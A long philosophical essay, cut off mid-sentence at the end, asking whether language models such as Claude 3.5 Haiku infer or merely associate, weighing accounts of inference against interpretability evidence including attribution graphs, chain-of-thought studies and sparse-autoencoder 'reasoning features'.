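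The Dallas prompt does not require the model to keep track of roles. Swapping "capital" and "state" gives "the state of the capital containing Dallas", which is not a sensible question. A system that registered only Dallas, a state and a request for a capital could still produce "Austin", so the experiment cannot show whether the model keeps track of roles.

Nanda's example is another reason to think that transformers do not treat text as an unordered bundle, since the model records that "Michael" was the previous token. But a system that answers both questions about Ann correctly might still be using links, provided that the links start from ordered configurations. "The mother of Ann's husband" is a familiar pattern with its own name, and a model could have learned to go from the pattern straight to "mother-in-law". A pair such as "the landlord of Ann's employer" and "the employer of Ann's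 landlord" would be harder to handle this way, because neither combination has a common name. The strongest test would use many unfamiliar combinations, so that a separate link for each becomes implausible.

Some associationists deny that human thought is as orderly as the objection about structure assumes, while others hold that conditioning can itself produce structured representations. Robert Rescorla, who studied learning in animals, argued in 1988 that his animals had formed a representation of a compound stimulus and associated that representation with other things, which goes beyond linking each part separately. Neural network results have also changed the discussion. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, describes an experiment by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in which a standard transformer, trained on a stream of artificial tasks, interpreted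 new combinations of familiar instructions about as accurately as people did.

An argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988 applies to such results. They argued that if a neural network cannot handle structure, it is a poor model of thought, and if it can, it merely implements the symbols and rules of classical computing in different hardware. Millière thinks the second conclusion is too hasty. Research suggests that trained networks partly separate roles from the items that fill them, whereas a classical program would separate them completely. If he is right, a model's links could carry roles even if the model does not follow rules in the classical sense.

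### Why associative training does not decide the matter

Højer's argument against reasoning in language models starts from their training, and learning to predict the next token sounds like learning which things go together. But associationism is several theories, as Mandelbaum and Millière explain, and a system can fit one without fitting the others. It may learn by association, store what it learns as associative links, move from one thought to another by association, or run on associative hardware. A network of weighted connections can run a classical computer program, so a system's associative hardware doesn't settle whether it is associative in the other three ways.

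Mandelbaum and Millière imagine a child whose father makes dinner every time he comes home. From this experience, the child may come to associate the thought that father is home with the idea of dinner, or may learn a conditional, that if father is home, dinner will come soon. Inference can also turn into association with practice, since a person who repeatedly draws a conclusion from the same premises may end up merely associating the two. Observing that one thought follows another therefore does not show whether the person inferred the second thought or only associated it with the first.

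In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) accepts part of the associationist case. He thinks a surprisingly wide range of AI systems, from language models to game-playing programs, learn by gradually adjusting in response to errors, and that the success of this method undermines the old argument that such learning is too weak to produce human abilities. He adds that the architectures of these systems go well beyond anything the classical associationists envisaged.

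Even learning from errors goes beyond simple pairing. In experiments that Leon Kamin published in 1969, rats first learned that a light predicted a shock. When a sound later accompanied the light, they did not learn that the sound predicted the shock too, although the sound and the shock occurred together every time. Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this by proposing that animals learn when an outcome differs from what they expected, and the light had already led the rats to expect the shock. Language models also learn from errors in prediction. Critics such as Fodor complained that such additions give up the simplicity that made associationism attractive, while its defenders regard them as refinements. The word "associative" is now used so loosely that we can infer little about what a trained model does from calling its training associative.

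### The argument from performance

Another argument starts from results rather than from training or mechanism. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Models had already won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Proponents argue that the model could not have retrieved the solution to the unit distance problem, because nobody had written it down. They add that a proof consists of steps that follow from one another, so a system that finds one must be reasoning.

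Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the model behind the unit distance result reasons as a human would, and he dismissed the suggestion that separate proof-checking software might have helped. As evidence, he pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI had released, but this was a summary that two human experts had rewritten using another OpenAI model. Outsiders therefore cannot follow the model's actual route to the proof.

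A new proof is strong evidence against Blockhead, whose table can contain only answers that someone has put there. It is weaker evidence against subtler alternatives. In the 1990s, a chess computer beat Garry Kasparov by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which surprised people who had assumed that this required something like human thought. Melanie Mitchell mentioned AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which in her words performs "some kind of incredibly complex statistical associations". The program works, but nobody knows what the associations are. Her own research found that reasoning models solved visual puzzles through surface-level shortcuts on a benchmark meant to test reasoning, so a high score does not show how a system reached its answers.

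Subbarao Kambhampati proposes approximate retrieval as an account of what the wrong reasons might be. He believes that a model draws on its memory of written reasoning to combine steps like those it has seen before, producing a plausible result that someone or something can then check. In his view, the words of a chain of thought help in roughly the way that mumbling to oneself can jog the memory, and they need not describe any reasoning. This would explain why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where training can reward correct proofs and programs that run.

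Some experiments support his view. In 2025 his group replaced a model's correct written steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not decline. Researchers at New York University had shown in 2024 that rows of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Another group found that 30 to 60 per cent of the written steps in openly available reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

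These findings undermine the idea that a model's text shows its reasoning, but they are much weaker evidence that no reasoning takes place. If a model reaches correct answers after writing dots, the computation must happen in its internal activity, and it could be retrieval or something else. Approximate retrieval is also hard to define. If it includes adapting stored steps to a problem that nobody has solved, combining them in a new order and discarding the failures, then it also includes much of what mathematicians do. The retrieval hypothesis is testable only if it predicts failures, for instance on problems that require a familiar procedure for more steps than the training examples contained. Kambhampati expects such a limit. In his view, Apple researchers exposed it in 2025 when they reported that reasoning models collapsed on puzzles above a certain complexity. He thinks newer models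 have raised the limit without removing it.

Bubeck dismisses the Apple results as the product of a training quirk that he says no longer affects models from GPT-5.5 onwards, though he said rerunning the tests would be interesting. The researchers who spoke to Quanta agreed that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones, whose workings are trade secrets. Bubeck also thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain their successes away. Mitchell replies that this depends on how the models are used. People might tolerate not knowing the mechanism when they can check each result, as with a proof, though she would still prefer the right answer for the right reason.

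The argument from performance also concerns a different process from the one that produced "Austin". The systems that prove theorems write at length before they answer, and other software often guides agents and checks their work. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote nothing before its one-word answer about Dallas. Even if proving a theorem showed that the whole process amounts to reasoning, the step from Texas to Austin within a single pass through the layers could still be only a learned association. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google suggested that a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, a standard that applies to both cases and does not depend on the word "reasoning".

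## What it takes for a step to count as inference

Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku infers "Austin" depends on what happens between its layers, but also on what inference is, and philosophers disagree about that. The same attribution graph can show an inference on one account and fail to show one on another. The case for calling the Texas chain an inference is short enough to set out in full:

1. A system infers when it reaches a conclusion through intermediate content that bears on the conclusion, and because of that content.
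2. The Texas features carry content that bears on the answer.
3. The Texas features cause the answer because of that content.
4. Therefore the model infers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. The definition in premise 1 is the most open to dispute, and it is easier to judge once the other two premises are clear.

### Concepts and propositions

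Premise 2 requires the Texas features to supply something from which a conclusion could follow. Conclusions follow from propositions, which are true or false, such as "Dallas is in Texas." Someone who says only "Texas" has named a concept but has not claimed anything. The labels in the Dallas graph also name concepts, so a critic can say that the graph contains a series of topics and no premises.

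In *Inference without Reckoning*, Siegel distinguishes inference from association by what a person responds to. In an inference, the person responds to information about something, for instance that the sky is dark. Her example of association is someone who notices that the sky is growing dark and then remembers to buy lightbulbs. That observation can be true or false, but the person is responding to the concept of darkness within it, and any other thought about darkness might have prompted the memory.

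One reply is that a feature's label may leave out most of what the model represents. Writing "Texas" in a form's box headed "State in which the city lies" makes a claim, even though the entry is a single word. Similarly, the Texas features are active alongside features for Dallas, "state" and "capital", and together they might represent the proposition that Dallas is in Texas. For that, the model would need something that, like the box's heading, marks Texas as the state in which Dallas lies.

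In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal activity itself, from its content, what that activity represents. Researchers use the word "feature" for both. Williams and colleagues say it is an open question how vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a research programme on this question, which he calls propositional interpretability. It would describe an AI system by the propositions it believes or aims at, as well as the concepts active in it.

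Trained networks partly separate roles from the items that fill them, which is some evidence that transformers have a rough version of the box. According to Millière, they do this with subspaces of internal activity that do not always work like separate memory slots. If so, the Texas features might be part of a proposition to some degree, which is hard to fit into any account that classifies every step as either inference or association.

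To test this, researchers could give a model the prompt "The capital of the state directly west of Texas is". The answer is Santa Fe, the capital of New Mexico, so Texas is no longer the state whose capital is wanted. If the Texas features still promoted "Austin" as strongly as they do on the Dallas prompt, the model would seem to be responding to the concept of Texas regardless of its role in the question. If most of that support disappeared, the model would seem to be tracking what the prompt relates to Texas and how. The swaps on the Dallas prompt cannot distinguish these possibilities, because each new place had the same role as the one it replaced.

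The conclusion of an inference must also be a proposition, but a language model produces a probability for a token. *Literal Perceptual Inference* takes a slightly broader view of inference than usual, counting changes in a person's degree of belief even if the person adopts no new belief outright. But the 98 per cent probability that Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned to "Austin" is a prediction about how a text continues. It probably reflects a fact about Texas here, because the prompt begins with "Fact:". If the text were a quiz contestant's wrong answer, the most likely next word could be "Houston".

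### Whether the content does any work

According to Premise 3, the Texas features cause the answer because of what they represent. Someone could object that later layers receive only numbers, and that the same numbers would have the same effects even if they represented nothing.

That objection would also rule out inference in brains, since one can say the same of neurons. A state's content can still explain its effects if those effects vary with what the state represents, as they did in the Dallas swaps. Someone who knew only what the swapped-in features represented could have predicted each answer, which would be a strange coincidence if their content were irrelevant.

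Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) give a subtler version of the objection in *Inferential Transitions*. They imagine someone who eats a banana every morning and looks forward to it every evening. In time, the thought "I will eat a banana tomorrow" leads by association to "I will eat something yellow tomorrow". The association arose because bananas are yellow, but from then on it operates independently of logic. Similarly, training linked Austin and Texas because Austin is the capital of Texas, but the link may now operate regardless of the facts.

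Argument would not remove such an association, but it can stop an inference. A person who learns that bananas are really red will no longer infer that a banana is yellow. The Dallas interventions changed the model's features without giving it any evidence, so a defender of premise 3 needs the kind of test in which the prompt states that Texas has a new capital.

Another defence of premise 3 would make the features' content depend partly on their effects. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies to language models the philosopher Robert Brandom's theory that an expression's meaning comes from its role in the inferences that language users treat as correct. If the Texas features have their content partly because they lead to "Austin", the objection that the content plays no part in that step fails. But the defence is circular here, because it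 uses the step to give the features their content and then uses that content to show that the step is an inference. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, makes the related complaint that the role of logical words such as "if" in inference cannot explain their content, because their content has to explain that role.

### The taking condition

According to premise 1, a system infers if it reaches a conclusion through relevant content and because of that content. A pocket calculator seems to be a counterexample. Suppose someone types 2 + 3 and then × 4. The calculator stores 5 and displays 20. The stored 5 is relevant to the answer, and if an engineer changed it to 6 before the multiplication, the display would show 24. This closely resembles the swap from Texas to California, but few people think a calculator infers anything.

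One could reply that a pattern of voltages in a calculator stands for 5 only because people designed it and read it that way, while a model's features acquired their functions in training without anyone assigning them. This would exclude the calculator because of where its content came from, but it's not obvious why that should change what kind of step the machine takes.

Boghossian asks what it is for a person to infer that the streets are wet from the beliefs that it rained last night and that if it rained, the streets are wet. In people, too, the beliefs have to do more than cause the conclusion. In an example he takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees a woman called Aline, drops his coffee as a result, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief that he sees Aline helped to cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other. A more direct connection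 would not be enough either. A depressed person's thought "I am having so much fun" may always lead immediately to the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, without the person inferring the second from the first.

Boghossian thinks that the depressed person does not take one thought to support the other. He builds on a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege to propose the taking condition, which says that to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The thinker can be wrong about both the premises and the support, since people sometimes reason badly. Siegel objects that the example of the depressed person has too little detail to establish much. In many fuller versions of the example, the person does infer, perhaps from the thought that having fun is an anomaly.

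Boghossian has other reasons for the taking condition. A mathematician should worry if she learns that one of her inferences makes its conclusion only probable, but a scientist need not. The natural explanation is that they took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. The condition also explains why it seems impossible for an ordinary person to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. Without a proof, that person cannot see the axioms as supporting the theorem.

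Nothing in the published Dallas graph represents one fact as supporting another. Even a feature that did so would not meet Boghossian's standard for inference, because his account covers only reasoning that a person performs while aware, or able to become aware, of why they move from some beliefs to others. He accepts that fast, automatic processes in people may work differently. A network's layer-by-layer processing looks much more like those automatic processes.

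Asking the model why it answered "Austin" would not help. Boghossian rejects the suggestion that someone's reasons are whatever they would cite if asked. What a person cites may be very good evidence of their reasons, but citing something cannot make it the reason they had at the time. A language model's explanation is weaker evidence, because the model could write "because Dallas is in Texas" from its knowledge of geography, however it had reached the answer.

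### Carroll's tortoise

The taking condition faces a difficulty that Lewis Carroll described in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Carroll's example was about a triangle, but the facts about Dallas will do:

- (A) Dallas is in Texas.
- (B) The capital of Texas is Austin.
- (Z) The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further proposition, C, that if A and B are true then Z is true. The tortoise accepts C and still does not accept Z, so Achilles needs D, that if A, B and C are true then Z is true, and so on without end. According to *Inferential Seemings*, a natural lesson is that appreciating how A and B support Z cannot require adding C to the premises, because then every inference would need infinitely many premises.

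Boghossian agrees that C must not be a premise. He considers treating it as a background belief, but then he would have to distinguish background beliefs from premises. A premise is a belief on which the thinker bases the conclusion, and this basing is what he was trying to explain. Beliefs about whether premises support a conclusion also seem too sophisticated for some reasoners. In his example, a child playing hide-and-seek sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and works out that the friend must be behind the hedge, although the child may have no concept of a premise. Shea describes the same difficulty in explaining how the thinker can appreciate that the conclusion follows without explicitly believing that it does.

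Boghossian considers whether a thinker takes premises to support a conclusion by following a rule, but he finds this explanation circular. It attracts him because a general rule would explain why a person can draw inferences of the same form about rain and about exotic kinds of space-time. The trouble is that following a rule seems to require inference. To follow a rule to answer every email immediately, for example, a person has to understand the rule, notice that an email has arrived, and infer that this email needs an answer now. Boghossian ends by treating rule-following as unanalysable, and he grants that this makes it hard to see what natural process inference could be.

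A version of the regress arises for neural networks. Suppose researchers found a feature that was active whenever one represented fact supported another, and showed that it helped to produce "Austin". To explain why this feature and the Texas features together led to that answer, they would have to point to the new feature's outgoing weights, because it would be one more node in the graph, connected to the output in the same way as the others. At some stage, activity has to lead to further activity without another feature representing that the step is justified. If Boghossian is right that the essential element of inference can't be analyzed, no graph could show whether a model has it.

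Some philosophers, including Wright (2012), avoid the regress by giving up the taking condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily credit to inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) replaces it with the requirement that an account of inference explain why it is odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". This requirement is based on the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzle about why it is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it".

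### Responding to information

If a thinker can infer without judging that the premises support the conclusion, something else must distinguish inference from mere causation. Siegel looks for the difference in how the thinker responds to information. In one of her examples, a person queuing at a post office comes to think that the clerk is kind because of the clerk's facial expressions, tone of voice and way of handling packages, but could not identify these cues. Siegel still counts this as an inference, because how justified the judgement is depends on how good those grounds are.

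A defender of the taking condition might say that the person in the queue at least thinks that something about the clerk shows kindness. Siegel accepts that this may be true but denies that this vague thought explains the judgement. In her view, the clerk's particular expressions and tones explain the judgement and also cause the vague thought.

On her view, a person can acknowledge the support for a conclusion just by responding to it, with no further state that represents the support. She compares this to amusement, which a joke can merit even if the listener can't pinpoint what is funny. She doubts that anyone can define the inferential response in other psychological terms, so she explains it by contrasting it with cases where it is missing. In one such case, a virtual-reality experiment, participants had to move tall yellow blocks to one side. Sometimes a block shrank after they picked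 it up. Many still put it with the tall ones, failing to respond to information they had from looking at it.

Something similar would have happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku if the direct link from Dallas to "say Austin" had produced the answer by itself while the Texas features were active. But the swaps show that the answer responds to the Texas features. On Siegel's account, it is still an open question whether the answer responds to the information that Dallas is in Texas or only to the concept of Texas. A test like the prompt about New Mexico would give evidence on this.

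But she also holds that an inference reflects well or badly on whoever draws it. Processes in early vision are sometimes called inferences, but she excludes them when their starting states cannot justify a belief. A critic could exclude the processing in a transformer's middle layers for the same reason. Interventions can show which features an answer depends on, but they cannot show that the model is justified in giving that answer, as opposed to likely to be right.

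Philosophers who want to allow for inference in animals relax the requirements differently. *Rethinking Inference* denies that inference needs language or explicit rules, and it classifies transfers of information along three dimensions instead of drawing a single line between inference and non-inference. On a related view, an animal makes a practical inference when it judges that its situation is like others of a certain kind and acts accordingly. To apply this view to a model, researchers would look for representations that group Dallas with other places in Texas and guide the answer. The Texas features come fairly close, although producing a token is an action only in a loose sense.

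The least demanding view of inference hardly depends on a model's internal states. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models make reasonably good inferences about a wide range of subjects, rather than merely repeating their training data. He asked one what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with a short leg, and it gave a sensible answer about the tilt and the effect of gravity. He argues that even choosing which remembered passage to reproduce is usually a hard inference problem, unless the prompt and answer appeared together as one sequence in the training data. To apply this view to the Dallas example, researchers would search the training data for the sentence. A model's good record on many subjects would not show whether it reached this particular answer by inference.

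### Rules built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have a more specific answer to the tortoise. Some rule has to take a thinker from premises to conclusion, but the thinker need not represent it, because it can be part of how the mind works. They call a step of this kind a bare inferential transition and give three conditions for it:

- The states before and after the step have parts in a definite structure, as a sentence has words. A photograph does not meet this condition, because one can cut it up anywhere and every piece still shows part of the scene.
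- The system works in such a way that states with the first structure lead to states with the second, unless something interferes.
- No other factor is responsible for the step.

The main example is modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". It works for any P and Q because it depends only on how the parts are arranged.

They cite a 2012 experiment to show that such steps need not be conscious. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, followed by "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice it. This made "q" easier to process. But when they saw "q" for 50 milliseconds instead, "p" did not become easier to process, although the first sentence had also brought "p" to mind. Spreading activation between the two ideas would not explain why the effect occurred only in the direction of the valid inference.

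The corresponding rule for the Dallas prompt is

F(a, b), G(b, c) ⊢ ∃x (F(a, x) ∧ G(x, c)),

where ⊢ means "therefore" and ∃x means "there is something, x, such that". Let F be "lies in" and G be "has as its capital". If Dallas lies in Texas and Texas has Austin as its capital, then Dallas lies in something that has Austin as its capital. The rule holds for any names and any relations, provided that the same b appears in both premises.

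To show that a model infers in this sense, researchers would need to find structured representations of both facts and a mechanism that combines them regardless of which places and relations they involve. Separate links from Texas to Austin and from California to Sacramento would not be enough. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a system with a routine that only goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". They do not count this step as inference because the rule the system follows is not a rule of logic.

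Errors alone would not show that a model lacks a general mechanism. A person who knows a rule can fail to apply it because of distraction or injury. Similarly, in a model that has the rule, a strong link from a city to a wrong answer could sometimes override it. But anyone who explains a model's errors this way has to find that interference, because otherwise no error could ever count as evidence that the model lacks the rule.

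### When a premise is missing

A formal inference is one that is good because of its form alone. The step from "Dallas is in Texas" to "Dallas is in the US" is invalid in formal logic, because the same form would allow "Dallas is in Texas, so Dallas is in France". It becomes valid if we add the premises that Texas is in the US and that anything in a place is also in any larger place that contains it.

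The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, and later Robert Brandom, held that many inferences, called material inferences, are good without extra premises because of what they are about. On this view, someone who understands what Texas is needs no further premise to get from "Dallas is in Texas" to "Dallas is in the US". The general principle about places only makes explicit what that person was already doing.

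Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum disagree. They say that the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured", which is also good because of its content, is an inference only if the person taking it has and uses the thought that red things are coloured. Otherwise the step is an association, even if it feels like an inference, and repeatedly presenting one idea without the other should weaken the association.

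The disagreement affects the Dallas case. The graph contains features for Texas and for capitals, but the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas may be stored only in the model's weights and never appear in its activity. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require a premise to be an actual state of the system, conscious or not, so on their view a connection in the weights would not count as a premise and the inference would be incomplete. A defender of material inference can accept the step without that premise.

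Lewis Carroll's dialogue about the tortoise shows that every reasoner must make some steps without representing what licenses them. So we can't object to the model just because some of its steps rest on weights alone. Philosophers disagree about how narrow such a step may be. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow only logical rules to work this way, while supporters of material inference also allow a step specific to Texas and Austin.

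Brandom's version requires more, because a person who makes a claim becomes responsible for giving reasons for it if someone challenges it. Arai and Tsugawa locate such norms in the stage of training where people rank a model's responses and developers adjust the model to produce the kind people prefer, though they acknowledge tensions between Brandom's theory and the way these networks process language. On this view, researchers would have to look inside the model and also test whether it defends "Austin" against a bad objection and gives it up for a good one.

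### The calculator and the quick answer

The accounts differ most clearly on two hard cases: the calculator, and a person who immediately answers "Austin" to the question about Dallas.

| Account | What researchers would need to find in the model | Calculator | Quick answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | A subject that takes the facts to support the answer and can become aware of why it answers | No inference | No inference if the answer simply comes to mind |
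| Siegel | A response to the information that Dallas is in Texas, in a system that can be justified or unjustified | No inference | Inference if the person responds to that information, even unawares |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Both facts as structured states, and a general rule that combines them | Rules and structure, but no thoughts | Inference only if both facts are active |
| Material inference, in Brandom's version | A reliable step from Texas to Austin, and sensitivity to challenges | No inference | Inference if the person can defend the answer |

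None of these findings is available for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Dallas interventions come closest to showing a reliable step from Texas to Austin, but they used only one prompt and did not include any challenge to the answer.

The calculator is a difficult case for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. It adds any two numbers that fit on its display by operating on the digits according to their position. It resembles their bare inferential transitions more closely in generality and structure than a link from Texas to Austin does. They can still exclude it because their theory is about transitions between thoughts and a calculator has none, but then structure and rules are not enough to make a machine infer. Boghossian quotes Philip Pettit's argument that a simple robot cannot reason because it can't ask itself whether one proposition follows from another. This argument excludes the calculator more directly.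 It might not exclude a language model, which can at least produce text that raises and answers such questions, though Claude 3.5 Haiku produced no such text before "Austin".

The person who answers at once may have remembered the fact from hearing it many times, or may have thought of Texas too quickly to notice. The two look the same from the outside. *Varieties of Inference?* (Malmgren 2018) describes beliefs that seem justified but do not clearly count as either inferentially or non-inferentially justified, and the belief behind a quick answer might be one of them. A quick answer does not show that the person is unable to reason. We could test that by naming a town they had never heard of, telling them which state it is in, and asking for that state's capital.

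## Whether a feature means what its label says

To apply any account of inference to a model, researchers must first know what its internal states represent, and usually they have only a label to go on. Some labels, such as "Texas", name things, but others, such as "reflection" or "reasoning", name activities and can lead readers to conclude that the feature performs them. But a feature can be active whenever a text contains reasoning and still do no reasoning itself. Similarly, a program that counted the word "therefore" would identify philosophy articles quite well without doing any philosophy.

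### McDermott's warning

AI programmers of the 1970s sometimes gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) called these names wishful mnemonics. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains that such names describe what a programmer would like a program to do rather than what it does. McDermott writes, in a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, especially himself. McDermott says the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

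McDermott applied the same test to diagrams of concepts. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind as an IS-A arrow from a node called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You* quotes his suggestion to rename the second node G1073, after which the claim "looks much more dubious".

An attribution graph also consists of named nodes and arrows, so one can try the test on the Dallas prompt. With codes in place of the group labels, features for Dallas excite group G1073, and G1073 and G1074 together excite a feature that promotes "Austin". This looks much less like a train of thought. But McDermott's HAPPINESS node contained nothing except its name, while G1073 has a record of the passages that activate it, and researchers can change it and see what happens to the answer. Features start out as numbers and researchers name them afterwards, based on evidence, though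 it is hard to say how much of the name that evidence supports.

### What a label rests on

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part has to become active when the input contains instances of the concept, and changing the part has to change the role the concept plays in the output. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it stops the network from doing sums it could do before.

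Automatic labels are based only on the first condition, because they just describe when a feature is active. To check such a label, researchers have a language model use it to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the feature's interpretability score.

Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to try to reproduce Anthropic's results. They could extract features and use them to change the output, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes.

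The first condition is much harder to check for reasoning than for a concept such as coffee. People can agree on which passages are about coffee, but to collect the right passages for reasoning, researchers would need to know when the model is reasoning. They instead collect text that looks like reasoning, such as written chains of thought, and search for features that are more active in it than in other text.

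### Forty-six features for thinking aloud

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, make a detailed case that reasoning features exist. They studied a small open model with eight billion weights, based on Llama and trained on written reasoning from the larger model DeepSeek-R1. They first compared how often words appear in DeepSeek-R1's working and in finished solutions to the same problems. Words of hesitation and second thoughts, such as "maybe" and "wait", were more common in the working. The researchers took the words with the largest difference in frequency, discarded those that are common in books generally, and chose ten of the rest as signs of reasoning.

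They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the model's 19th layer and gave each feature a score, which they call ReasonScore:

ReasonScoreᵢ = nearᵢ × Hᵢ^0.7 − elsewhereᵢ.

Here nearᵢ is feature i's share of all feature activity from two tokens before to three tokens after each of the ten words, and elsewhereᵢ is its share of the activity in the rest of the text. Hᵢ ranges from 0, if the feature responds to only one of the ten words, to 1, if it is equally active around all of them, so a feature that merely detects "wait" gets a low score. The researchers took the 200 features with the highest scores, read the passages that activate them, and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

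Next the researchers amplified these features while the model solved problems. Nine of the 46 raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by at least half a percentage point, 29 changed it little or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then ran further tests on the best nine and on one more that shortened the model's output. On AIME-2024, a set of hard competition problems, the model scored 53.3 per cent with no feature amplified and 66.7 per cent with the best feature amplified.

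That gain of 13.4 points amounts to only four problems, because AIME-2024 has just 30. It is also the best result among several features that the researchers had already selected for good performance on other mathematics problems. Still, all seven features for which they list results raised the model's AIME-2024 score by at least one problem. Most of them also made the model write more, which might help by itself. But the feature with the largest gain made it write slightly less, so extra length does not explain that result.

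Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in the original Llama model, before its reasoning training. They counted a feature as present if the original model's sparse autoencoder had one with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

| Model that the autoencoder examined | Text that the model read | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Original | General | 0% |
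| Reasoning | General | 0% |
| Original | Reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of training |

The third row is evidence against the features being simple word detectors, because the original model was reading the same kind of text, full of the same words, and the features hardly appeared. But the method is rough. All 46 features came from the reasoning model reading reasoning text, so a perfect method would have found all of them in the last row, and this one missed at least 40 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that further training may rotate a feature, so that the comparison misses it even though it still exists.

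*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a search that, like ReasonScore, starts from words. It looks for features that make the keywords of a particular reasoning strategy more likely. Amplifying such features redirected models from wrong lines of reasoning to correct ones and raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

### Inserting words into ordinary text

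A feature chosen for its activity around certain words may have more to do with the words than with the thinking they express. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this possibility directly. They call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
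- It does not respond to other text just because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- It stays active when someone rewrites a piece of reasoning in a different style and vocabulary but keeps the logic.

Ma and colleagues found their candidate features by contrasting two kinds of text, as several earlier studies had. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, for instance, Chen, Plaat and van Stein compared features in small models that solved mathematics problems with and without a chain of thought. Ma and colleagues took their reasoning text from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and from a collection of general questions with written reasoning, and their other text from a large collection of ordinary web pages. They cut all the text into 64-token passages and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. Then they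 ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text divided by their pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. The average d of these candidates was between 0.68 and 1.04, which by convention is a medium to large difference.

For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. In the simplest version, they put three tokens at the start of the passage, scattered them through it, or substituted them for other words. They also tried short phrases, with and without the words that usually come before them. If a feature represents reasoning, inserting three tokens should barely change its activation.

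In the paper's 14 main configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning texts, the inserted tokens raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the candidate features. The paper gives this range for all 22 of its configurations, but some of the supplementary ones fall outside it, with shares as low as 43 and as high as 96 per cent. These shares include features with small effects (an effect size, d, of only 0.2) and use whichever way of inserting tokens worked best for each feature. The results vary more when large effects (a d of at least 0.8) are separated from the rest.

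| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Large effect | Medium or small effect | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 22 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, a middle layer | General questions | 1 | 42 | 57 |

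The DeepSeek rows are the most relevant to ReasonScore because Ma and colleagues used the sparse autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues trained. But Ma and colleagues chose their candidates differently, so their 100 features don't necessarily include Galichin and colleagues' 46.

### Counterexamples written by a model

Many candidates passed the inserted-token test, and Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examine up to 20 of them from each configuration. For each feature, Gemini received the passages and tokens that activated it, proposed a hypothesis about what it detects, and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that fitted the hypothesis, which counted if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages. The second was a paraphrase of one of those passages, which counted if the activation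 fell below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

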